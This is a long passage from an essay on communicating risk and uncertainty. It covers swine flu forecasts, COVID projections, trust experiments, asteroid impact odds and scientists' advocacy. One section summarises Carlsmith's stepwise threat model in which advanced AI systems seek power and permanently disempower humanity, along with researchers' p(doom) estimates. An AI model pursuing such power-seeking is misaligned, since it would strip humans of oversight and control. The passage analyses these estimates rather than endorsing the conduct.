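| 10 March | Most members of the government's vaccine committee | Private odds of 2 to 20 per cent that the virus would spread, which they did not discuss |
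| 13 March | David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) | "A strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |

No new evidence arrived in those five days. The committee had estimated the odds that the virus would spread, and hardly any of its members expected it to be as deadly as the 1918 flu. If the chance of it spreading and the chance of it being that deadly were each 2 per cent, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. Mathews treated the two questions as one and doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled.

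Sencer later blamed others for bringing up 1918. Sencer and Millar (2006) write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the CDC had deliberately played it down. But the second "fact" in Sencer's own memo was that the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and he then gave the number of Americans who had died.

President Ford announced on 24 March that the government would try to vaccinate everyone in the country. Vaccinations began in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Then doctors noticed cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate that vaccinated people were 7.6 times as likely as others to develop it. That was about ten extra cases per million vaccinations,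 or some 450 in all. Sencer and Millar argue that the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. It was not spreading, and officials halted the programme on 16 December. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer in February.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme in the United States did not prevent a pandemic, because the virus had disappeared months before the first injection. Hardly any other country vaccinated its population, and none had an outbreak. But the advisory committee's private estimate of a 2 to 20 per cent chance of a pandemic was reasonable. It is consistent with no pandemic occurring, and most of that range is above the about 3.5 per cent at which vaccination would have paid for itself. The health secretary, David Mathews, however, based his request for public money on a prediction that turned out to be false.

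Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, had suggested making the vaccine, storing it, and deciding in advance what evidence would justify using it. CDC staff had already rejected storage, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. Edwin Kilbourne, the committee's most worried member, still defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Neustadt and Fineberg side with Alexander in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. They suggest that a second outbreak of a set size could have started the injections automatically, and report that leading sceptics in the states thought they could have vaccinated people within two months of such an outbreak.

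Two months might have been too slow for a virus like the one in 1918. But the plan Sencer chose included no agreed reason for officials to stop. Ford had no grounds for changing course as long as a pandemic remained possible, and the programme continued until the vaccine itself was hurting people.

### The pandemic of 2009

A new H1N1 flu virus (swine flu) appeared in Mexico in the spring of 2009, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Most cases were mild, and by the following winter politicians were asking who had profited from the alarm. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from 47 national parliaments. Paul Flynn, the British MP who reported on the matter for the assembly, called the outbreak "a pandemic that never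 really was". In June 2010 PACE adopted a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, which stated that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger and raised concerns about the influence of drug companies.

WHO asked an outside committee to investigate, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who already had long experience with the subject. The committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found "no evidence of malfeasance", but it also found that WHO had given critics reason for suspicion. WHO's official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a disease had spread, yet one of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO changed that wording without announcing the change. It also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret and never found a clear way to tell people how severe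 the disease was.

The definition mattered in practice because, according to *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), several European governments had "sleeping contracts" that committed them to buy vaccine as soon as WHO declared a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended triggers of this kind, but these contracts depended on the wrong sign, since a mild virus that spread widely would activate them just as surely as a deadly one.

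Much of the argument over exaggeration relied on a misleading count of the dead. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 flu deaths worldwide by August 2010, but doctors never test most people who die of flu, and many of these deaths are recorded as pneumonia or heart disease. Researchers therefore estimate the toll by comparing deaths during an outbreak with the usual number, or by multiplying the number of people infected by the share who die.

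| Source | Deaths from H1N1 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | About 18,500 | Confirmed cases to August 2010 |
| Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* | 123,000–203,000 | Respiratory deaths, April to December 2009 |
| Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic* | 151,700–575,400 | Respiratory and heart deaths in the first year |

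Even by these estimates, the 2009 pandemic was not a catastrophe. Using the same method, Simonsen and colleagues put respiratory deaths in an ordinary flu season at 148,000 to 249,000. But between 62 and 85 per cent of those killed in the pandemic were under 65, compared with 19 per cent in a normal season. CDC (2012) reports that the pandemic's victims lost about three times as many years of life as the same number of people killed by flu in a typical season.

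Geography also influenced the quarrel, because the European parliamentarians were judging the pandemic from a region where relatively few people had died of it. Europe had only 6 or 7 per cent of the world's deaths, and death rates in some countries of the Americas were almost 20 times those in most of Europe.

The death toll in 2009 was low because the virus was milder than people had feared, and Fineberg wrote in his preface to the review that "we were lucky this time". WHO's defenders cannot use the preparedness paradox to explain the low toll, because the vaccine arrived too late to make a difference, as Simonsen and colleagues note. British officials handled the same uncertainty better in one respect, because they kept publishing new figures. They cut their worst case from 65,000 British deaths in July 2009 to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and eventually counted 457.

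### The 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known forecast of the coronavirus pandemic. It was really a set of forecasts, each for a different response:

| Response in Great Britain | Forecast deaths |
|---|---|
| None, and people behave as usual | 510,000 |
| Isolating the sick and their households, and shielding people over 70 | About 250,000 |
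| Distancing for everyone and closing schools as well, on and off for two years | From about 6,000 to just under 50,000 |

The first figure came from a scenario in which 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus and just under 1 per cent of those infected would die. The team called this scenario "unlikely". A week later the government ordered people to stay at home.

On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the new restrictions, deaths would probably stay below 20,000. The next day Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, told reporters that the British forecast had come down from half a million to 20,000. Ferguson had not changed his forecast. The higher figure, in the first row of the table, assumed no restrictions, while the lower one, in the third row, assumed restrictions like those the government had just imposed. Columnists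 and politicians still cited the supposed change for years as proof that the scientists had panicked.

Events could test only the forecasts that assumed restrictions, and those were much too low. By March 2022 about 190,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with the disease on their death certificates. The government had relaxed and reimposed its rules later than the model assumed, and more contagious variants had appeared, though vaccines had saved many lives. Critics of Imperial could have cited Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths as a failed prediction, but it was wrong because it was too optimistic.

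Nobody can test the projection of 510,000 deaths directly, but researchers could check one of its two main assumptions, the share of infected people who would die. Blood surveys in England in the summer of 2020 found that about 6 per cent of adults had caught the virus, and that about 0.9 per cent of those infected outside care homes had died, almost exactly as the team had assumed. The Italian province of Bergamo, where the virus spread widely before anyone imposed restrictions, had about 6,000 more deaths than usual that spring among 1.1 million people. The same rate would have meant about 350,000 deaths in Great Britain, although Bergamo's population is somewhat older.

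The assumption that people would behave as usual is much weaker. In April 2020 researchers at Uppsala University used a model based on Imperial's to forecast about 96,000 deaths in Sweden under its existing, fairly relaxed policy. By the end of July Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000. Many Swedes had stayed at home without an order, and many Britons would have done the same. So 510,000 was a fair estimate of how many could die if people ignored the virus, but it was too high for a case in which the government did nothing and people still took precautions.

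### Saying in advance what would count as a mistake

Later researchers could check Imperial's work because the team had published a separate estimate for each response. In 1976 Mathews wrote only that the virus "will kill" a million people, so people could check his prediction only by waiting.

The vaccine committee could have given its advice in a form that people could judge. It might have put the chance of a pandemic by the following spring at 2 to 20 per cent, and the chance of one like 1918's far lower. It could have recommended making the vaccine at once but starting injections only after a second outbreak, and added that the danger would probably be over if the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak there. By September, everyone would have known why the alarm was ending, and the CDC could have stood down without seeming to admit a blunder.

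With some dangers, however, waiting for a sign would do too much harm. In March 2020 British coronavirus cases were doubling every three or four days, so a government that waited two more weeks for better evidence would have faced about 16 times as many. In such cases it makes more sense to act before better evidence arrives and to announce at the start which findings would justify stopping.

Stating the conditions does not prevent misquotation either. Ferguson's team put the words "in an unmitigated epidemic" in the same sentence as the 510,000 figure, and Birx still left them out.

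## Does admitting uncertainty weaken a warning?

Birx left out other people's qualifications, but scientists often leave out their own, as Hansen did in 1988 when he refused to put a small flaw in his model on record. His fear that it would cast doubt on everything else has some basis in psychology. People tend to be most persuasive when they speak with confidence, a pattern called the confidence heuristic, as the psychologist Lauren Howe explains in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*

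Whether an admission of doubt does harm depends largely on the kind of doubt. A scientist who expects the sea to rise by about four feet could add any of these:

| Kind of admission | Example |
|---|---|
| A numerical range | It could rise by as little as one foot or as much as seven |
| A verbal hedge | The rise could be somewhat higher or lower |
| Disagreement among experts | Some scientists expect much less |
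| Something nobody can know | Storms will make the damage worse in ways we can't predict |

### Ranges and hedges

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) describe five experiments with 5,780 people that compared giving a numerical range with hedging in words. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Those given the unemployment figure read that 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group also read that the true figure lay between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, and another that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a hedge.

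The researchers then pooled their four online experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium:

| | Numerical range | Verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The last experiment used a live story on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers taking part. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others saw the same figure followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no measurable effect on trust in the number or the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and got a similar result, with a range slightly lowering trust in the number but not in its source.

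The comparison favours numbers a little, because the unemployment range showed readers that the error was at most about 5 per cent, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" left them free to imagine a much bigger one. Numbers can also reduce trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in which people read about wearing glasses as protection against COVID-19. Showing the margin of error beside a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy in Norway, though not significantly so in the United States. It also made people less willing to wear the glasses, which is reasonable if the benefit is in doubt. Admitting uncertainty can therefore persuade fewer people to act even when the audience still trusts the scientist.

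Very short hedges have mixed effects. Van der Bles and colleagues found that readers hardly noticed the word "estimated". But *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that people rated conclusions containing "might" or "suggests that" lower for credibility and impact. The same people did not object to every limit on a claim, since they found past-tense conclusions, which describe only what the researchers observed, more credible than sweeping present-tense ones.

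Words are also a poor way to convey how likely something is. In IPCC reports "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, and "very unlikely" means 10 per cent or less. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues reported that people in 24 countries took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, which made likely dangers seem less likely and remote ones more likely. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw only the IPCC's phrases disagreed widely about what numbers they meant, so two people can accept the same warning but have very different ideas of how likely the danger is.

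### Disagreement and things nobody can know

Howe and her colleagues gave 1,174 American adults a sea-level forecast. Adding both a best and a worst case raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, Stanford (2019) reported. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019) reports that a worst case alone did not have this effect. Perhaps the best case reassures people that the scientist isn't just trying to frighten them.

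Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". Among them, the gain disappeared, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the central forecast. However, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) lists the effect of the combined message as not significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that admitting unpredictable effects cancelled the benefit of the range than that it reduced trust below the level for the central forecast alone. The extra sentence also introduced a second danger, and some readers may have reacted to that.

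Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 publications, with 68 experiments on 38,947 people. Disagreement among experts did the most damage: it had negative effects in 17 of the publications, and they found no case in which it helped. Giving ranges or probabilities either helped or had no effect, and admitting a gap in knowledge sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Disagreement may do more harm because an expert's rejection of a claim is evidence against it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people trusted experts less when half said that aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the link was uncertain.

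The review's conclusions are slightly too simple. In several of the 17 publications, the only negative effect was that readers thought scientists were less certain, which is the right conclusion when scientists disagree. The review also lists an exception to its finding about ranges. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, giving a range raised trust but lowered perceived expertise, the other part of credibility. The reviewers' own experiment on 2,247 Americans, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019), found that disagreement did some harm when the subject was climate change but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

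Newer meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found that admitting uncertainty has very small effects. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. Disagreement made attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations and numerical uncertainty by 0.15, though the last figure is based on only three results. Neither changed credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 had individually found no effect.

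Dries and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used invented communicators. Those communicators had not faced years of attacks the way Rowland did from industry and Sagan did from weapons designers. Hiding disagreement can also backfire. In a 2014 experiment by the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, news of a stronger consensus increased support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who did not. Gustafson and Rice suggest that the second group saw the consensus as collusion.

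The benefits of admitting uncertainty may come only later, when the forecast changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a trial in which people heard a government representative talk about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Mentioning uncertainty did not necessarily reduce trust at first. When participants later learned that the vaccine worked less well than the representative had said, trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard about the uncertainty. Most experiments measure trust minutes after a single message and would miss this effect.

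### The asteroid that probably wouldn't hit

Astronomers regularly have to publish forecasts they expect to change. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the world's clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, would pass some 46,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth in 2028. He called the chance of a collision small but "not entirely out of the question". The story made headlines around the world. The next day astronomers found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, and the corrected orbit had it passing about 960,000 kilometres away. Two NASA scientists, Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans, also showed that a collision in 2028 was practically impossible even on Marsden's original data, from which he could have calculated a probability instead of describing the risk only in words.

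The International Astronomical Union then set up a voluntary review in which specialists would check an impact prediction within 72 hours, before anyone announced it. Such a review can catch calculation errors, but it can't supply missing data. In November 2000, astronomers announced, after completing a review, that an object called 2000 SG344 had a 1-in-500 chance of hitting Earth in 2030. Within about a day, they found older observations that ruled out that impact.

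In 1999 astronomers also adopted the Torino scale, devised by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It combines the chance and energy of a collision into a single number from 0 (no real hazard) to 10 (certain global catastrophe). Level 1 originally meant an event "meriting careful monitoring", which sounded alarming for objects that nearly always proved harmless. Astronomers changed the label to "normal" in 2005.

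A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. On 27 January 2025 the calculated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent, which put it at level 3. The chance then tripled in three weeks and practically vanished in another, for reasons that apply to most such asteroids:

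1. A few weeks of observations fix an orbit only roughly. By 2032 the asteroid could be anywhere along a very long, thin strip of space, and the Earth covers a small part of that strip.
2. More observations shorten the strip. The Earth stays the same size, so as long as it is still on the strip it covers a larger share of it, and the probability rises.
3. If the asteroid is really going to miss, the strip eventually becomes so short that the Earth is no longer on it, and the probability collapses. If it is going to hit, the probability keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

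Suppose the best estimate is that the asteroid will miss by a distance m, the uncertainty in its position (one standard deviation) is σ, and the Earth's width is D. While the Earth is small compared with σ, the chance of a hit is roughly:

P = D / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−m²/2σ²)

As σ shrinks, the first part of the formula grows and the second part gets smaller. The chance is highest when σ equals m. With an Earth 13,000 kilometres wide and a miss of 100,000 kilometres, the formula gives:

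| Uncertainty in position | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 400,000 km | 1.3% |
| 200,000 km | 2.3% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | 0.007% |

In real cases the best estimate also changes, but NASA's figures for the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth followed much the same course. They rose from 2.3 per cent on 7 February to 3.1 per cent on 18 February, then fell to 1.5 per cent the next day and 0.004 per cent by 24 February.

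It is fairly ordinary for an asteroid's estimated chance of impact to rise from 1 to 3 per cent. If 300 asteroids each have a 1 per cent chance of hitting, about three will hit, and the forecast for each of those must pass 3 per cent on its way to 100. If the forecasts are accurate, only 3 per cent of the asteroids that reach that figure will hit, so about 100 of the 300 will reach it and about 97 of those will miss.

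In late January, before the asteroid's impact probability rose, the European Space Agency (ESA) explained that such probabilities often go up at first and then drop quickly to zero. Some newspapers still presented each increase as worse news about a "city killer", but anyone who had read the explanation could recognise the sudden drop as what the astronomers had expected. In the early 1980s, by contrast, opponents of regulation used changing ozone estimates as a reason to wait. The asteroid episode wasn't an experiment, so we can't be sure that the explanation protected trust, but the episode is consistent with the vaccine trial.

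### Putting a number on doom

Some AI researchers state a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and call it their p(doom). Many of these numbers are overall impressions. Others come from breaking the danger into steps, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in 2021 for the period up to 2070. He estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

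| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to make such systems safe than to make unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
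| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. Critics can see which step they reject, but the result is sensitive to each guess. Raising both of the 40 per cent estimates to 60 would bring it to almost 12 per cent, and Carlsmith himself later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked. Carlsmith dealt with this by making each estimate depend on the earlier steps, but all six are still personal judgements.

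People also use p(doom) for different events. In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation made such numbers widely known, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put it at over 10 per cent within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

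### What researchers say when asked

In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave different groups different versions of the question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

| What might cause it | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% |
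| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The more specific question probably got a higher answer because describing how the disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine. Wording made an even bigger difference to the researchers' forecasts of progress. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116.

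O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for predictions treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the summer of 2024, instead of asking for probabilities, the team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. Only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, the most common worry. Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not.

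That conclusion goes too far. The question measured salience, or how high people rank an issue among their concerns, and allowed each person only one worry. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Related worries were also counted separately. Another 4.0 per cent of the answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0 per cent the development of superintelligent or sentient AI, and 1.0 per cent human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up to 10.4 per cent, almost the same share as malicious use, although some answers may have counted in more than one category. The open question does show that few researchers worried most about extinction, which the median of 5 per cent could not show.

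Researchers can give seemingly contradictory answers even within one survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research, and suggests teaching them its basic concepts. But worry may be what leads people to study the subject, so teaching the least worried experts might not change their minds.

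All three surveys had selection problems. Only about 5 per cent of the people the London team invited completed its survey, and about 10 per cent of those Field invited responded. Grace's and O'Donovan's surveys also predate the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, so neither is a good guide to what researchers think now.

### Two meanings of 10 per cent

Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside compare it with the risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, where almost nobody would accept 10 per cent. Engineers can estimate an aircraft's failure rate by dividing accidents by flights, but nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction this way.

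Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain theory of AI is correct, that disaster is almost certain if it is, and that disaster is almost impossible if it isn't. Her p(doom) is about 10 per cent, but she doesn't expect one advanced AI system in ten to kill everybody. She thinks that either nearly all of them would or hardly any would, and that she might soon learn which from good research. Her estimate could therefore change a lot, whereas one more test would hardly change a well-measured failure rate of 10 per cent.

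The public's alarm is partly justified, though. A passenger who hears that there is a 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw in the plane's design has as much reason to stay on the ground as one who hears that one flight in ten crashes. If researchers mean the number seriously, it justifies the same precautions however they arrived at it. Researchers who have no idea should say so instead of giving a number, because listeners will reasonably take it at face value.

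The 3 per cent chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was not a failure rate either, since the asteroid was always going to either hit or miss. But it was calculated from measured errors and well-tested laws of motion, and NASA and ESA arrived at similar peaks of 3.1 and 2.8 per cent. For AI, Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. To the public this looks like experts disagreeing. In Gustafson and Rice's review, such disagreement did more damage than giving a range. The one-sentence statement of 2023 avoided the problem by giving no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

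## Do scientists lose trust when they campaign?

The signatories of the one-sentence statement of 2023 did not ask for any particular law. Many scientists likewise describe a danger in public but won't campaign for a remedy, because they fear that people would stop trusting them, and perhaps other scientists too. In Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, John Kotcher, a communication researcher who used to work at the US National Academy of Sciences, described strong pressure within science against anything that resembles advocacy.

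### Reporting, widening and arguing

Roger Pielke Jr., the political scientist who criticised the use of RCP8.5, described four roles open to scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He imagines how each would help a visitor who is looking for somewhere to eat. A "pure scientist" would hand the visitor some research on nutrition and leave. A "science arbiter" would answer factual questions, such as which restaurant is closest. An "honest broker" would give the visitor a guide to every restaurant in town, while an "issue advocate" would recommend one.

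Pielke thinks a democracy needs all of these people. He objects to scientists who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also thinks the right role depends on the issue. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, and a scientist only has to explain where it is heading. In a dispute over values, such as abortion, more facts won't produce agreement, so a scientist who wants to help has to either widen the options or argue for one.

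Critics object that silence has political effects too. When a government won't act unless somebody pushes it, experts who stay quiet help the people who want nothing done. Sherwood Rowland asked what use it was to have a science good enough to make predictions if scientists then just waited for them to come true. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) rejects most arguments that scientists cannot avoid politics. It makes an exception only for rare cases in which the scientific benefits of political involvement outweigh the loss of public trust. As stated, that test would not count the skin cancers that the ozone treaty prevented, because preventing them is not a benefit to science.

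Most people seem to want scientists to be involved in policy, at least in general. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues, is the largest survey on the subject, with 71,922 participants. About 52 per cent thought scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23 per cent thought they should not advocate particular policies. *Survey Says Most People Trust Scientists* (2025), by Marques, Mede and colleagues, also reports relatively high trust in scientists in most of these countries.

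Public support for advocacy by scientists depends on how the question is asked, however. In an earlier survey by Cologna and colleagues, 74 per cent of Americans and 70 per cent of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans to choose between two roles for scientists in October 2024, 51 per cent wanted them to take an active role in policy debates and 48 per cent wanted them to stick to establishing facts. People may also like advocacy in principle but dislike a scientist who advocates something they oppose.

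### Dr Wilson's opinions

To see how people react to actual advocacy, Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University invented a scientist called Dave Wilson. In the summer of 2014 they showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of Wilson and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The researchers varied the message of the post, as *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) describes:

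- a recent finding about the climate
- the risks and effects of climate change
- the pros and cons of several policies
- a general call for action
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants
- a call to build more nuclear power plants

Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for nuclear power, and then only slightly. His call to limit emissions from coal plants did not noticeably reduce it, and neither proposal noticeably reduced the credibility of climate scientists in general.

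One post by a stranger is a very mild form of campaigning. One of the researchers points out in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* (The Conversation) that participants never saw the interview, that Wilson said nothing partisan, and that he looked like many people's idea of a scientist, an older white man. Nobody had attacked him, and he had no record to hold against him. Reactions to a single post also don't show what readers would think of a scientist after ten years of op-eds, marches and arrests.

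The experiment was also too small to detect modest losses reliably. About 206 people read each message, so a simple comparison of two messages would miss a true fall of 0.2 standard deviations nearly half the time. Kotcher's result rules out a collapse in trust, but a scientist could still lose some trust each time they campaign, and those losses could add up.

In a larger experiment, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, gave Wilson a newspaper article instead of a Facebook post and showed it to 2,453 Americans. He described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read nothing more, while others also read a call for a law to warn the public, or for a more controversial law that would make people act. On flu, for example, the first law would put up signs about hand washing and the second would require every American to get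 a flu shot each year. The researchers later found errors in their data, and the table uses the figures from Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Correction*. They show how far each proposal moved Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with the article that only gave information:

| Topic | Law to warn people | Law to make people act |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
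| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |

Only the loss over flu shots and the three gains of 0.26 or more were statistically significant. Calling for a law therefore helped Wilson more often than it hurt him.

Wilson lost credibility when he called for compulsory flu shots but not over the stronger climate law, though readers rated the two almost equally controversial (3.6 and 3.5 out of 5). Controversy alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. The difference may lie in what readers thought of his motives. When he called for compulsory flu shots, they thought he cared less about serving the public and more about his political views. They could also see that he was trying to persuade them, but readers who thought so did not find him less credible, and in the flu and climate articles they found him slightly more credible. The researchers did not vary his apparent motives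 at random, so people who already disliked Wilson may have assumed his motives were bad.

In the newest experiment, from the Netherlands, 996 people read an article about replacing garden tiles with plants (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*). In one version, an invented professor answered as what Pielke calls a science arbiter, who sticks to factual questions. In the other, he urged everyone to remove their tiles and the government to help. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But they felt no more inclined to change their own gardens, and the advocate did a little worse among people who were less worried about the climate.

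Real scientists may lose more trust when they campaign. Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist at Stanford University, showed people film of actual climate scientists who either explained only the science or also called for political action. COMPASS's *On advocacy and trust in science* reports the results for 548 people who had a household income below $50,000 or no education beyond high school. Adding the call for action cut the share who trusted the scientist from 48 to 32 per cent, and the share who trusted scientists in general from 60 to 52 per cent. These falls are much larger than any in the Wilson experiments, but they come from one subgroup, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find a large effect by chance.

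### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, mainly because of Donald Trump's handling of COVID-19. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new page design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

Learning of the endorsement made Trump supporters 0.85 standard deviations less confident that *Nature* was well informed and 0.63 less confident that it was unbiased. When Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37 per cent of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with about 23 per cent of those who knew about the endorsement. The news also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by 0.13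 to 0.16 standard deviations, a drop that Kotcher's experiment would probably have been too small to detect.

Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose only slightly, and the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. *Nature* replied in an editorial that inaction also does harm. It does, but an endorsement that persuades hardly anyone does little to prevent that harm. Zhang measured trust only once, soon after people had read about the endorsement, so the loss may have faded. *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, published in The Conversation, describes a separate study in which journal endorsements also reduced trust in science, most of all among conservatives.

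Individual scientists make their party loyalties public far more often than journals do. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44 per cent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five contested issues, such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7 per cent of ordinary users. They then showed 1,704 Americans invented scientists, each with a short biography and a real tweet. The table compares each scientist's credibility with that of a politically neutral one:

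| The scientist seemed to be | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| A moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| A moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| A strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

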